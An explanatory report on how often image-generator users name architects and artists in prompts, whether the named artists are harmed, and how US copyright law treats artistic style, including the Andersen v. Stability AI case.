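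Hadid also leads Kapwing's keyword count, which runs to August 2025 and has the same limits as its figures for artists. Her name appeared in 63,103 Midjourney prompts, more than the next five architects' names combined. Wright came second with 13,361, according to My Modern Met's *These Artists, Architects, and Directors Are the Most-Used Prompts for Generative AI*. Hadid's total is slightly higher than Leonardo da Vinci's and about a quarter of Alphonse Mucha's.

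### Two students and 53 prompts

A log of prompts can make naming look like a widespread habit when only a few people do it. In the Oulu study, Paananen and colleagues recorded 588 prompts from architecture students designing a culture centre. Only two students named an architect:

- One wrote "zaha hadid" in 18 prompts and "frank lloyd wright" in two.
- The other wrote "renzo piano" in 33 prompts.

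That makes up to 53 prompts that name an architect, or 9% of the 588 prompts. The number would be slightly lower if any prompt named both Hadid and Wright. The 588 prompts came from 15 of the 17 students, because the researchers lost the other two students' prompts.

The names added up because the students typically wrote a prompt, looked at the result, added or changed a few words and tried again. These sequences averaged 8.4 prompts, so a name in the first prompt could easily reappear in the next seven. The longest sequence in the study had 24 prompts, so the student who named Piano must have used his name in at least two sequences.

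With so few people, one person's choice has a large effect. If the second student had left out Piano's name, the rate would have been 3.4% instead of 9%.

The other students mostly reused words from the design brief, such as "floorplan" and "facade". Nine of the 17 had never used an image generator before. The task may also have discouraged students from naming architects or designers, since it asked them to develop their own concept.

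The same uncertainty applies to the Midjourney logs on a much larger scale. Ploennigs and Berger did not analyse individual users' backgrounds, to respect their privacy. Their 0.7% could come from many people who occasionally name an architect or from a much smaller group who do it all the time.

### Names in place of style terms

An architect's name, like an artist's, is a quick way to ask for a look. It may be especially useful for modern buildings because many have no familiar style label. In the log of 101 million prompts, the most common architectural styles were Art Nouveau, Gothic, Baroque and Art Deco. Bauhaus came eighth and "Contemporary" tenth. The architects named most often, however, were mostly modern.

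One explanation is that people have a word for a Gothic cathedral but not for a building like one of Zumthor's, so they use his name. The comparison between style terms and architects' names is loose, because many people who type "Art Nouveau" want a poster, not a building.

*Words, Spaces and Generative AI* (Horvath, 2026) describes psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people can picture a chair more easily than the broader category of furniture. This may also help explain why users name architects, since "Zaha Hadid" is much easier to picture than "contemporary architecture", at least for someone who knows her buildings.

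Users also combine names with styles. Ploennigs and Berger found that users paired Hadid's name with "Islamic" more often than with any other style. They do not say what these users wanted, but users can include an architect's name as one of several influences without wanting a faithful imitation.

People do not choose only the names that work best. Ando was among the most popular architects on Midjourney, although his name mostly produced generic houses when researchers tested it in Stable Diffusion 1.5. His name may have worked better in Midjourney, or users may have kept typing it even though it had little effect.

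### How architecture firms use names

Zaha Hadid Architects is the best-documented professional user of an architect's name in prompts. Patrik Schumacher, who runs the firm, said at a round table in 2023 that it was using DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for early ideas on most of its projects (Dezeen, *ZHA developing "most" projects using AI-generated images says Patrik Schumacher*). He said of the firm's prompts, "Nearly all of them have 'Zaha Hadid' in the prompting".

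The rest of each prompt was short. One asked for a "Zaha Hadid museum" seen from the air and included the initials of the Dongdaemun Design Plaza, a building by the firm in Seoul. *Architect's Sketchbook*, an article about the same event, gives two more prompts, one with "Baku", where Hadid designed the Heydar Aliyev Center, and one for a tower in a mountain landscape. The name supplied the firm's house style, and the other words specified the building type, viewpoint and setting.

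Staff then selected 10% to 15% of the images to develop as 3D models. Schumacher compared the process to a design meeting, where a lead architect refers to earlier projects and waves their hands to explain an idea. The firm also showed some of the raw images to clients.

The firm therefore probably helped to put Hadid at the top of the rankings that both Ploennigs and Berger and Kapwing mention. But to account for her whole lead over Wright in Kapwing's count, it would have had to write almost 50,000 of the prompts on Midjourney's Discord, which seems unlikely, particularly as it was also using two other generators.

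Building Design reports that the firm has moved from ready-made tools such as Midjourney to its own software, whose prompts would not appear in a public log. The firm also changed its name to ZHA in June 2026, according to Domus' *Schumacher removes Zaha Hadid’s name from the practice* (2026). A search for "zaha hadid" would miss prompts that used only the initials. However, older captions contain the full name, so people have a practical reason to keep typing it.

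Other practices get a particular style without relying on a name. *AI for Conceptual Architecture* (Horvath and Pouliou, 2024) explains that the Austrian firm Coop Himmelb(l)au has used generators that were trained on images from its own office and take a picture as input instead of text. The RIBA Journal describes a practice that prefers Stable Diffusion because architects can control the result with their own sketches. It also reports that Tim Fu, who used to work at Zaha Hadid Architects, turned a photograph of crumpled paper into images that evoke the work of that firm and of Gehry.

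None of this shows how often ordinary architects type names. In a 2024 survey by the Royal Institute of British Architects, cited in *Lost in translation* (Jaruga-Rozdolska and Zaguła, 2025), 59% of respondents said they never used AI on their current projects, and only 2% used it on all of them. Many of the people naming architects in the early logs were therefore probably enthusiasts rather than architects. By August 2026, Horvath was describing generative AI as commonplace in architectural practice, but no public log covers that change.

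Names may also be less useful in some newer tools. Horvath describes one that produces editable building models and another that generates bridge structures from descriptions such as "a 60 metre span bridge". A tool like the second needs dimensions and supports, which an architect's name doesn't provide.

### How training affects the words people choose

Architectural training gives people more names to use, but it also gives them more ways to describe a building without naming anyone. There is little evidence about which effect matters more.

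For *The Unseen Hand* (2025), Canossa, Toender and colleagues asked 25 design and technical students to create a Brutalist medieval castle with Midjourney in 30 minutes. They used a questionnaire to measure each student's experience and knowledge of visual design, then correlated the scores with the students' prompts on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feature of the prompts | Correlation with visual experience and knowledge |
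|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.61 |
| References to a medium, such as painting or photography | 0.50 |
| References to artists, genres, movements, artworks or image collections | 0.44 |

Students with more visual training referred more often to genres, styles and movements (a correlation of 0.44), but the researchers found no strong evidence that they named more individual artists. Even the first result is uncertain, because it is one of 11 correlations tested on only 25 people. The researchers did not count architects separately, and the task already gave students a style term, "Brutalist", so they had less need to name anyone.

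Jaruga-Rozdolska and Zaguła ran a smaller study in Łódź, Poland, in 2024. They asked 14 architecture students with no experience of AI design tools to describe a building for Midjourney. The published prompts mention materials, colours, surroundings and styles. One describes an antique skyscraper "inspired by ancient Rome", and another describes a university building as high as the Eiffel Tower. None of the published prompts names an architect. The instructions probably influenced this, since the researchers told students to describe features such as function, material, scale and dominant colour.

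Naming a subject saves the user no effort if the generator has not learned that subject well. Zaguła also tried naming a building, the Baroque Wilanów Palace in Warsaw. Prompts in English gave poor results, and prompts in Polish gave worse ones. He got better results by having Midjourney describe a photograph of the palace and then correcting the description.

*Using customized GPT to develop prompting proficiency in architectural AI-generated images* (2025) describes a course that taught students to specify a subject, medium, environment and style. In one exercise, students tried to match a hidden prompt, and software scored how close they came. One hidden prompt described a tropical villa on a coastal cliff in watercolour, so adding an architect's name would not have helped.

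*Boosting Architectural Generation via Prompts* (2024) provides a long list of architects to name in prompts. The list begins with Wright, Le Corbusier and Hadid, and later repeats Le Corbusier under his birth name, Charles-Édouard Jeanneret-Gris. The birth name probably works less well, because captions rarely use it.

Professional vocabulary can also hinder users. Students in Oulu who wanted a floor plan tried "plan drawing" and "plan view" with little success. One concluded that "you would have to be more creative and forget the architectural terms". Paananen and colleagues still recommended that architecture schools teach a detailed vocabulary for describing designs to a generator, though they did not recommend teaching lists of architects.

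### Interior, product and fashion designers

No study appears to have counted how often users name interior, product or fashion designers. The best evidence comes from designers who are on Wikipedia's list of architects. Among the names on that list, William Morris ranked third in the log of 58 million prompts. Ron Arad, who is known for furniture as well as buildings, came 13th, ahead of Santiago Calatrava. Neri Oxman, a designer who works with biological materials, came 21st, just ahead of Louis Kahn. These results suggest that users name some designers as often as famous architects, but they cover only designers who are also listed as architects.

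Interior design is a common subject. In the log of 101 million prompts, "interior" was the third most frequent architectural keyword and about six times as common as "exterior". *Anatomy of a Prompt* (Vo, 2025) examined 276 interior design prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion prompts. All contained the word "style", but Vo's main counts do not show how many followed it with a designer's name.

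Vo also studied 246 architectural prompts from the same source. "Archdaily", the name of an architecture website, appeared in more than 70% of them. The share may be this high because many were versions of the same few prompts. The result also shows that users can ask for the look of professional architecture by naming a publication instead of a person.

The evidence on product and fashion design covers designers who use generators, not users who name designers in prompts. *Architect's Sketchbook* reports that the industrial designer Ross Lovegrove used Midjourney and DALL-E 2 to develop ideas for cars, furniture and suitcases. It also mentions the first AI Fashion Week, in April 2023, which showed collections by more than 350 designers who had worked with generated images.

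Kapwing's count cannot fill the gap, because none of its categories covers fashion, interior or product designers.

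## Are the people named harmed?

Some artists say that prompts using their names have hurt them, and their accounts are specific and credible. But nobody appears to have measured how much work or income an artist loses because people use that artist's name in prompts. Most economic studies measure competition from generated images in general, which also affects illustrators who are never named in prompts.

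A named prompt could hurt someone in at least four ways.

| Possible harm | Evidence that would show it | Could it happen without the name? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost commissions | Clients who use a named prompt instead of hiring the artist | Yes, if the client describes the style or uploads a picture |
| Search results full of imitations | Counts of real and generated pictures in searches for the name | Much less easily |
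| Imitations that people take for the artist's work | Wrong credits, or tests that ask buyers who made a picture | Yes, but the name makes it likelier |
| Loss of control over a personal style | Uses that the artist objected to or would have refused | Yes |

O'Reilly's *Beyond Imitation* gives a hypothetical example of lost income. If the company behind the card game *Magic: The Gathering* added "in the style of greg rutkowski" to its prompts instead of hiring Rutkowski for the next set, he could point to the income he had lost. Loss of control is harder to value in money, and an artist can suffer it without losing a sale.

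### Greg Rutkowski

Rutkowski has illustrated *Magic* cards and several video games. In September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion was released, he was already one of the artists its users named most. According to MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022), he was surprised and thought at first that it might help him reach new audiences. Then he searched for his name to see whether a client had published one of his pieces, and found pictures credited to him that he had not made. He feared that within a year he would be unable to find his own work online.

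He had added English descriptions to his online pictures, of the kind that help people with visual impairments, and these may have contributed to the problem.

By July 2023, Greg Rutkowski was worried that the imitations would confuse people who were just discovering him. According to a caption in the BBC's *AI: Digital artist's work copied more times than Picasso*, even he would struggle to tell the imitations from his own paintings. Hyperallergic's *He's Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* says images falsely credited to him were drowning out his real work in searches.

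This is good evidence that some images were wrongly credited, but these accounts don't show how many. Rutkowski doesn't mention a lost commission in either interview. He expressed a fear about the future, telling MIT Technology Review that the practice was "starting to look like a threat to our careers". He did not blame the people who typed his name.

There is stronger evidence that Rutkowski lost control of his work. He and other artists asked Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, to remove their work from its models. Someone then built a generator to imitate him, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*.

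### Hollie Mengert

Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, learned from friends and fans in 2022 that a stranger had made an AI model of her style. Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations and released the result for anyone to use. Users added "holliemengert artstyle" to their prompts. Baio (2022) interviewed both of them for *Invasive Diffusion*.

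Kalu had not known Mengert's work before helping another user who had tried to imitate it with poor results. The training took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2.

Mengert found it invasive and said she would have refused permission. She could not have given permission for some of the pictures, because they belonged to clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House.

She also thought the imitation was poor. It had her colours and brush textures, but not the expressions and relatable characters that she believes people hire her for. That made the use of her name worse, because it was attached to pictures she didn't recognise as her style. Rutkowski had nearly the opposite complaint, that people couldn't tell the imitations from his own work. An imitation that carries an artist's name can damage their reputation whether it is good or bad.

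Kalu told Baio that he had used Mengert's name partly to avoid seeming to hide her influence. Artists often ask for credit, but Mengert did not want it for a model she had never agreed to. After hearing her objections, Kalu renamed the model "Illustration-Diffusion" and added a note that she was not affiliated with it. The model was still trained on her work, and two days later he released another based on 40 images by the comic-book artist James Daly III.

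### The Studio Ghibli wave

The wave of Ghibli-style pictures began in March 2025, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator and users started restyling their photographs and favourite memes. *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) describes a man in Germany who uploaded a photo of his cat and liked the result so much that he considered hanging it on the wall.

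The person or studio named in a prompt is not necessarily the one who loses work. Someone who asks an image generator to draw their cat in the style of Studio Ghibli is very unlikely to have commissioned the studio instead. If anyone loses a sale, it is probably an independent artist who draws pets in an anime style and isn't named in the prompt.

OpenAI clearly benefited. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, switched to a Ghibli-style profile picture and announced that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour. Karla Ortiz, an illustrator who was suing other image-generator companies, told O'Brien and Parvini that OpenAI was using Ghibli's name, work and reputation to promote its products, and called this exploitation. Megumi Ishitani, a director of the anime series *One Piece*, said the images tarnished Ghibli and treated it cheaply, according to Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative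 AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*

The studio also had no say in what the pictures showed. As part of the trend, the White House posted an image of a Dominican woman in tears, which GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* discusses.

Many critics shared a 2016 clip in which Ghibli's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki calls an AI demonstration "an insult to life itself". CTV News' *Copyright questions loom as ChatGPT's Ghibli-style images go viral* reports that the illustrator Jayd Ait-Kaci thought Miyazaki's hostility to the technology made the trend for Ghibli-style images especially malicious. The demonstration was an animation of a writhing body that dragged itself along by its head, which reminded Miyazaki of a disabled friend. He said he would never want to use the technology in his own work, but he was not talking about imitations of Ghibli.

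The studio's leaders sounded much less upset when they eventually spoke. In August 2026, the director Goro Miyazaki, Hayao's son, said they "didn't think much of it", though it would be a problem if someone made a lot of money from it (GamesRadar+'s *Studio Ghibli is "not feeling negative" about the AI Ghibli filter trend*). The following month, the chairman, Toshio Suzuki, said he had turned down interviews because he expected people to get bored. He also thought anyone with a little knowledge could see through the imitations (Zotomayor, 2026, *Studio Ghibli producer ignored the "Ghibli-style" AI art trend*).

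It is therefore hard to argue that the wave did the studio serious financial harm. Ortiz's complaint can still be valid, because a company can profit unfairly from a name without leaving the name's owner worse off. The studio's calm about fans' pictures is also not permission to train on its work. In October 2025, a Japanese trade group that includes Ghibli asked OpenAI to stop training its video generator, Sora 2, on members' work without permission (GamesRadar+'s *Japanese content trade group whose membership includes Studio Ghibli*).

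### What working artists report

Few illustrators are as secure as Studio Ghibli. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional artists, mostly in North America and Europe, between October 2025 and January 2026.

| Question about generative AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Believe they compete with it | 80% |
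| Say it has reduced their opportunities for income | 90% |
| Say it has reduced their job security or made their clientele less stable | 75% |
| Say it has reduced their income | 54% |

The gap between 90% and 54% suggests that many artists see their prospects shrinking before their earnings fall. A few reported the reverse, including an illustrator who said the spread of AI art had brought in more customers.

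These percentages probably overstate the effect on artists as a whole. The researchers recruited most respondents through social media and told them the survey was about AI's impact on the workplace, which may have attracted people with strong complaints. The questions also covered AI in general, so the answers don't distinguish artists who lost work to imitators from those who lost work to prompts that named no one.

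Some respondents feared that people would mistake their work for AI output. One had started recording how they made most pieces, as proof. Artists whose names are popular in prompts may face more of this suspicion because people have seen so many generated pictures that resemble their work, but the survey did not test that.

*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) cites a survey in which 75% of the creative-industry executives surveyed believed that generative AI would eliminate, reduce or merge jobs.

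Illustrators interviewed for *Copying style, Extracting value* (2024) were not worried that a generator could get close to their work. They regarded the result as a shallow copy. But a shallow copy may be enough for a client, so an illustrator who is right about its quality could still lose the job.

### Studies of artists' output and sales

Economists have looked for broader effects on websites where artists post or sell their work. Two of the three studies below examine what happened when an image generator arrived. The third, described in Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, tracks photographers after the stock-photo site Unsplash released some of their pictures for AI training.

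| Study | Artists affected | Comparison group | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Illustrators on Pixiv, a Japanese art site | Comic artists on the same site | 10.1% fewer posts |
| Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI* | Digital artists on DeviantArt | Craft artists on the same site | 21% fewer works |
| Unsplash study | Photographers in the AI dataset | Similar photographers outside it | About 40% fewer uploads |

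Kim and colleagues provide the most detail on how competition works. They studied the October 2022 launch of NovelAI, a generator specialising in anime-style pictures. By November, about 22% of Pixiv's new illustrations were AI-generated, but only 4% of its comics were, because the generator could not reliably keep a character consistent from panel to panel. The researchers could therefore use comic artists to estimate roughly what would have happened to illustrators without NovelAI.

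Illustrators who linked to commercial pages, such as paid subscriptions, posted 14.3% less. Illustrations also attracted fewer bookmarks, which matters because attention on Pixiv brings artists paying subscribers. The decline was larger among people who drew characters from series that AI users also favoured, such as *Pokémon*. This is persuasive evidence of competition over subject matter, but not over any artist's name.

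A drop in posting also doesn't show that artists earned less. DeviantArt included artists' work in its training data by default when it introduced its generator, so some of the artists in Lin's study may have held pictures back to protect them from being used for training. The Unsplash result also concerns training, since those photographers uploaded less after their work went into a dataset.

Samuel Goldberg of Stanford and a colleague found that AI increased sales on an image marketplace but displaced human creators, according to Waikar (2025) in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*.

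### What a name is worth to a buyer

*Generative AI and Artists* (Wang, Bell and colleagues, 2023) is the study that comes closest to isolating the effect of an artist's name. It used Stable Diffusion to generate 50,000 pairs of pictures. The prompts in each pair were identical except that one ended with "in the style of" and an artist's name.

Online workers chose their favourite in 5,000 of the pairs, and the researchers trained a model on those choices to predict preferences for all 50,000. The model predicted a split of about 50.9% to 49.1% in favour of the named prompts. The advantage is tiny, but it is an average over 50 artists and all kinds of subject, including combinations nobody would choose.

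The researchers then tested whether people would pay for the difference. They showed 200 people T-shirt designs at various prices, and estimated the value of each style from the choices people made:

value of a style = effect of the style on choice / effect of one dollar on choice

Alphonse Mucha's style had an effect of 1.16, and each extra dollar had an effect of 0.15 in the other direction, so his style added $7.52 to the value (the rounded figures give about $7.70). The photographer Ansel Adams's style added $3.44 and the anime director Shinichiro Watanabe's added $2.12, while Frida Kahlo's reduced the value by $2.71. Only the results for Mucha and Adams were clearly different from zero.

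In a second experiment, 168 people chose wall art in ten artists' styles. A named style added $4.67 on average, though the amount varied widely between people.

Some sellers profit directly from this value. In *Artists as Digital Assets*, mxeddie (2024) searched the marketplace PromptBase for several artists' names and found many people selling prompts for imitating those artists.

None of this shows that the artist lost $4.67. Mucha is dead, so a buyer who pays extra for a Mucha-style T-shirt takes no commission from him. A living artist loses money only if the buyer would otherwise have paid the artist or a licensed seller. The study also compared named styles with no added style, so a careful description of Mucha's borders and flowing hair might have raised the price just as much.

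No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to separate the harm done by names from general competition. One way to do it would be to track artists' commissions before and after generators became popular:

effect of being named = change for often-named artists − change for similar artists whom users seldom name

If commissions fell by 15% in the first group and 10% in the second, being named in prompts might account for 5 percentage points of the fall. But often-named artists also tend to have more pictures in the training data, so generators may imitate them better even when nobody types their names. A stronger test would be to follow the same artists before and after a popular generator blocks their names or stops responding to them. If their commissions recovered while similar artists' did not, the use of their names in prompts had probably reduced their commissions.

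### Imitation, scale and consent

Artists have always learned by imitating each other. "The history of art is the history of people borrowing", writes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, whom Kapwing quotes. Rutkowski's own fantasy scenes use classical painting styles. On this view, typing his name into a prompt is a faster version of what art students do, and Rutkowski has no more right to object to it than earlier painters would have had to object to his work.

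The usual reply is that speed and scale change the effect. A student may need years to learn to paint like Rutkowski, and can then make only a limited number of pictures. The legal scholar Geddes (2026) argues in the *Arizona State Law Journal* that this difficulty used to protect artists from convincing copies, and that AI has almost eliminated it. According to Geddes, a generator can now produce pictures in an established artist's style within seconds, which undercuts the artist's market and makes authentic work harder to find.

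This is a good reason to treat generators differently from students, but how strong it is depends on how much artists lose. *When Style Becomes Substance* (2026) points out that people may recognise an artist's style in a picture even if its maker never names the artist, so the reason also applies to pictures made without using a name.

Artists can object that they never consented without proving that they lost income. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) cites interviews with 20 creative professionals who expected to be asked for consent, credited and compensated. Mengert's case shows why it matters that consent comes first, since she was credited without having consented.

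Artists have never needed permission to work in someone else's style, so lack of consent is a weaker objection to imitating a style alone. It is a much stronger objection to training a model on a particular person's pictures or putting that person's name on the result, both of which Kalu did.

McCormack and colleagues, who tracked the changing names in prompts, conclude that imitating surface features does not threaten human art. Some artists agree, including Harry Hambley, who draws the internet character Ketnipz. He told the BBC that people like the personality behind the drawings, which an imitator can't really tap into. This may be true of art in general, but it is little comfort to an illustrator whose clients mainly want those surface features.

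Being named could also make an artist better known, as Rutkowski first hoped. Wang and colleagues suggest that the exposure might increase an artist's visibility but dilute the value of their name. They did not measure either effect. Many of the people who learn a name from a prompt want to make pictures themselves, so they may be unlikely to become clients.

Some artists invite people to use their names. The musician and artist Holly Herndon has a public model on the Whitney Museum's website that tags every image with "Holly Herndon", so that future generators may learn from the pictures. She also helped launch Have I Been Trained, a site where artists can check whether their work is in a training dataset. She evidently accepts generators using her name, provided she has some control over what they associate with it.

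### Architects and their estates

None of these accounts of harm comes from an architect or an architect's estate. This is weak evidence that architects are unharmed, because the interviews and economic studies are mostly about illustrators and photographers.

Architects will probably lose less work. A picture can replace an illustration, but a client who wants a building still needs a workable design and someone to take responsibility for it. Hadid, the architect Midjourney users name most, died before these generators existed, and her former firm has used her name in prompts for its own projects.

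The risk is probably greater for architects who depend on selling an early concept or an interior. If a generator had learned the name of a small local practice, a homeowner could ask for a room in its style and give the picture to a builder. Well-known architects are more likely to be credited with buildings they didn't design. A generated "Zaha Hadid museum" can look like a photograph of a finished building, and someone searching for her work may not realise the building doesn't exist.

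## Does copyright protect an artist's or architect's style?

Copyright generally does not protect style. It protects particular works, such as one of Greg Rutkowski's paintings or the design of one Hadid building, so other people are free to make new work in the same style. Losing commissions to imitators therefore does not by itself give an artist a copyright claim. The stronger claim is usually that a developer copied the artist's pictures to train an image generator, but no US court appears to have reached a final decision on whether such copying infringes copyright.

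### Ideas and expression

Copyright covers the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. Any illustrator can paint a knight fighting a dragon, because that is an idea, but a particular painting of the fight, with its own poses, setting and lighting, is expression. The boundary is a matter of judgement, because as a description of the painting gets more detailed, at some point anyone who followed it closely would be copying the painting.

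Style is mostly a matter of ideas, which copyright does not protect. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (July 2024), the U.S. Copyright Office adds a practical reason to leave style unprotected, since people usually cannot define an artist's style separately from a particular work. The law professor Pamela Samuelson told the Office that a style is "far too abstract" to protect if people can identify it only by looking at several works together. Most users who name an artist or architect in a prompt want that kind of style. Someone who types "Mucha", for example, usually wants the features that recur across his posters, not the contents of one of them.

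Frochte's measurements of painters' styles show how hard it would be to decide which painter owned which style. Isaac Levitan's landscapes were, on average, closer to Ivan Shishkin's than to each other. Shishkin was the older painter, so if he had owned his style, he might have been able to stop Levitan from painting forests.

Some legal scholars think the usual rule is too simple. Benjamin Sobel, whom the Office cites, argues that copyright sometimes covers part of what people call style. In his view, courts already protect some interests that span several works, such as those in fictional characters. This gives film studios an advantage over illustrators. A prompt for Darth Vader may well produce a protected character, while a prompt naming Ralph McQuarrie, who helped design him, may produce only a new spaceship in McQuarrie's style.

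### How courts compare two pictures

To win a US claim about a generated image, the copyright owner has to show that it copies a particular work and takes enough of that work's protected expression. Courts call the second requirement "substantial similarity". The version of the test that California's federal courts use appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023), an early ruling in the main lawsuit by artists:

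1. The extrinsic test compares specific expressive elements of the two works objectively.
2. The intrinsic test asks whether an ordinary, reasonable observer would find the expression similar, without help from experts.

Suppose an illustrator has painted a knight fighting a dragon on a broken bridge, and someone uses the illustrator's name to generate another dragon picture. The table shows roughly how much each shared feature would count.

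| Feature in both pictures | Likely weight |
|---|---|
| A knight fights a dragon | None, because the subject is an idea |
| Warm light and loose brushwork | Little or none by themselves |
| A low viewpoint that makes the dragon look bigger | Little, because many artists use this device |
| The same broken arch, the same pose and the dragon coiled around the same pillar | A lot |

A picture with only the first three features would probably be lawful, even if fans mistook it for the illustrator's own work. Adding the fourth could make it infringing, even if the generator changed the colours.

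A shared style can still support an infringement claim when two pictures also have more specific similarities. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a federal judge in New York compared a film poster with Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover, which shows a few Manhattan blocks in detail and the rest of the world shrinking into the distance. The poster had a similar composition and similarly drawn buildings. The judge ruled for Steinberg and treated the shared style as relevant because style is one ingredient of expression.

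To decide whether an image is substantially similar, a court compares it with one protected work. CLIP and style classifiers compare it with an artist's body of work, so a high score from them is not evidence of substantial similarity on its own. The near-copies that researchers extracted from Stable Diffusion are much better evidence for a copyright claim than the far more common images that share only an artist's look.

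In July 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed a freelance artist's claims that Hachette Book Group had used AI to make covers for Sandra Brown's novels from his copyrighted art. The artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The case may continue, as "For Now" in the title suggests. The ruling means that an artist who sues over a cover must still prove what it copied from his work, even if it was made with AI.

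In the other case, EVOX Productions sued Stability AI, Runway AI, DeviantArt and the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July over about 104,000 of its car photographs, which it says were in the LAION datasets. Stability AI replied in October that EVOX is trying to protect a photographic "look", made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting, with its claim about generated images, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). A hearing is due on 11 January 2027.

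Stability AI's argument is strong if the generated images share only those features, since white backgrounds are common in product photography. It would be much weaker against an output that reproduced a particular EVOX photograph. It also doesn't affect EVOX's separate claim that the companies copied its photographs for training. Stability AI's defenses to that claim are fair use and a missed deadline.

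### The argument for protecting style

The main argument for changing the law is Geddes's point about speed and scale. Artists could manage without a legal right over their style when convincing imitations were slow to make. Commenters told the U.S. Copyright Office that AI imitations can harm the market for an artist's own work, and in some cases already have.

An anonymous artist told the Office that on 29 November 2023, the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation. Copyright law may offer no remedy, because the imitation need not resemble any particular painting.

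The Office called these concerns serious but did not recommend protecting style in a new federal law on digital replicas. It thought other laws, including those against misleading customers, might deal with unfair imitation, and that artists should remain free to build on earlier styles. It left room to reconsider if existing law proves inadequate.

Adobe, which makes its own image generator, proposed a narrower right to the Office. Its Federal Anti-Impersonation Right would let artists sue people who intentionally use AI to imitate their personal style for commercial gain. Fans and students who weren't seeking commercial gain would not be liable, nor would an illustrator who happened to paint like someone else. A prompt that names an artist could help prove intent, but courts would still have to decide which features belong to that artist's personal style and which are common to artists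 who paint the same subjects, such as dragons.

The case for a new right is strongest for working illustrators with a recognisable manner and clients who would accept a cheap substitute. There is still little evidence that such artists lose income because their names are used in prompts, rather than because of AI competition in general. The Office's caution is therefore reasonable, although artists bear any losses that occur before better evidence is available.

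### Style in claims about training

A claim about training concerns copies that a developer made before anyone typed a prompt. The LAION-5B dataset contains web addresses instead of images, so a developer must download the images to train on them. These downloads are complete copies, and the copyright owner can bring a claim over them without finding a similar output. The dispute is usually over whether the developer has a defence.

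In the US, that defence is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) lists the four factors courts weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney over training and over images of their characters, and Midjourney relies on fair use in its defence.

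Style also matters under the fourth fair use factor, which concerns the effect on the market. In the third part of its study, on training, the Copyright Office wrote that imitating a creator's style may affect their market even if no output is substantially similar to a particular work, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*. On this theory, many lawful imitations of Rutkowski's style could help to show that copying his paintings for training was unlawful.

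This theory could give artists some indirect protection for their styles, which is why critics object to it. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, in *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI*, calls the theory "brand new" and "fringe" and says it treats an abundance of creative work as a harm. Copyright has never guaranteed an artist freedom from lawful competition. The reply is that the competitor here made its product by copying the artist's own pictures. An art student who learns by looking does not normally copy on the same scale.

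In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about whether competition from AI-generated work counts against fair use when a model is trained on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use and compared the authors' worry about competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria thought that large amounts of competing work could often defeat fair use, but he ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced evidence of such competition.

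The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since ruled against a defunct legal research startup in another dispute over AI and copying. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. None of these decisions settles the matter for image generators. Evidence of lost commissions may matter as much as evidence about how the models work.

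### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

In January 2023, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed the lawsuit most relevant to named prompts, a proposed class action on behalf of other artists. They sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, whose DreamUp generator uses Stable Diffusion.

Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the case in October 2023, though he let the artists rewrite many of their claims. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims because neither had registered the works, and Andersen could sue only over 16 collections she had registered. Her claim that Stability AI had copied her work for training survived.

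The artists had also argued that every generated image was a "derivative work", a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation or an adaptation. This would have made every output an infringement, even if it resembled no one's picture. Orrick doubted that such a claim could succeed without substantial similarity. The artists had weakened their claim by admitting that outputs were unlikely to closely match any training image.

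He wrote, however, that the artists might strengthen the inference that Andersen's protected work remained in the model if they could show that the products let users create new works by referring to her works by name.

The artists took up this suggestion in their second complaint. Seven more artists, including Rutkowski, joined the case, and Runway AI became a defendant. The complaint included examples of images made with the artists' names. According to Revision Legal's *Update on AI and Copyrights*, the artists dropped the claim that the outputs were derivative works.

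In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the new complaint on 12 August 2024. The table sets out the copyright theories in the case.

| Theory | What supposedly infringes | Result by August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Copying the artists' pictures to train a model | Still in the case |
| Model | The trained model, as a copy or adaptation of the pictures | Still in the case |
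| Distribution | Giving other people a model that contains the pictures | Still in the case |
| Inducement | Releasing a product that leads users to infringe | Still in the case against Stability AI |
| All outputs | Every generated image, as a derivative work | Dismissed in 2023, then dropped |

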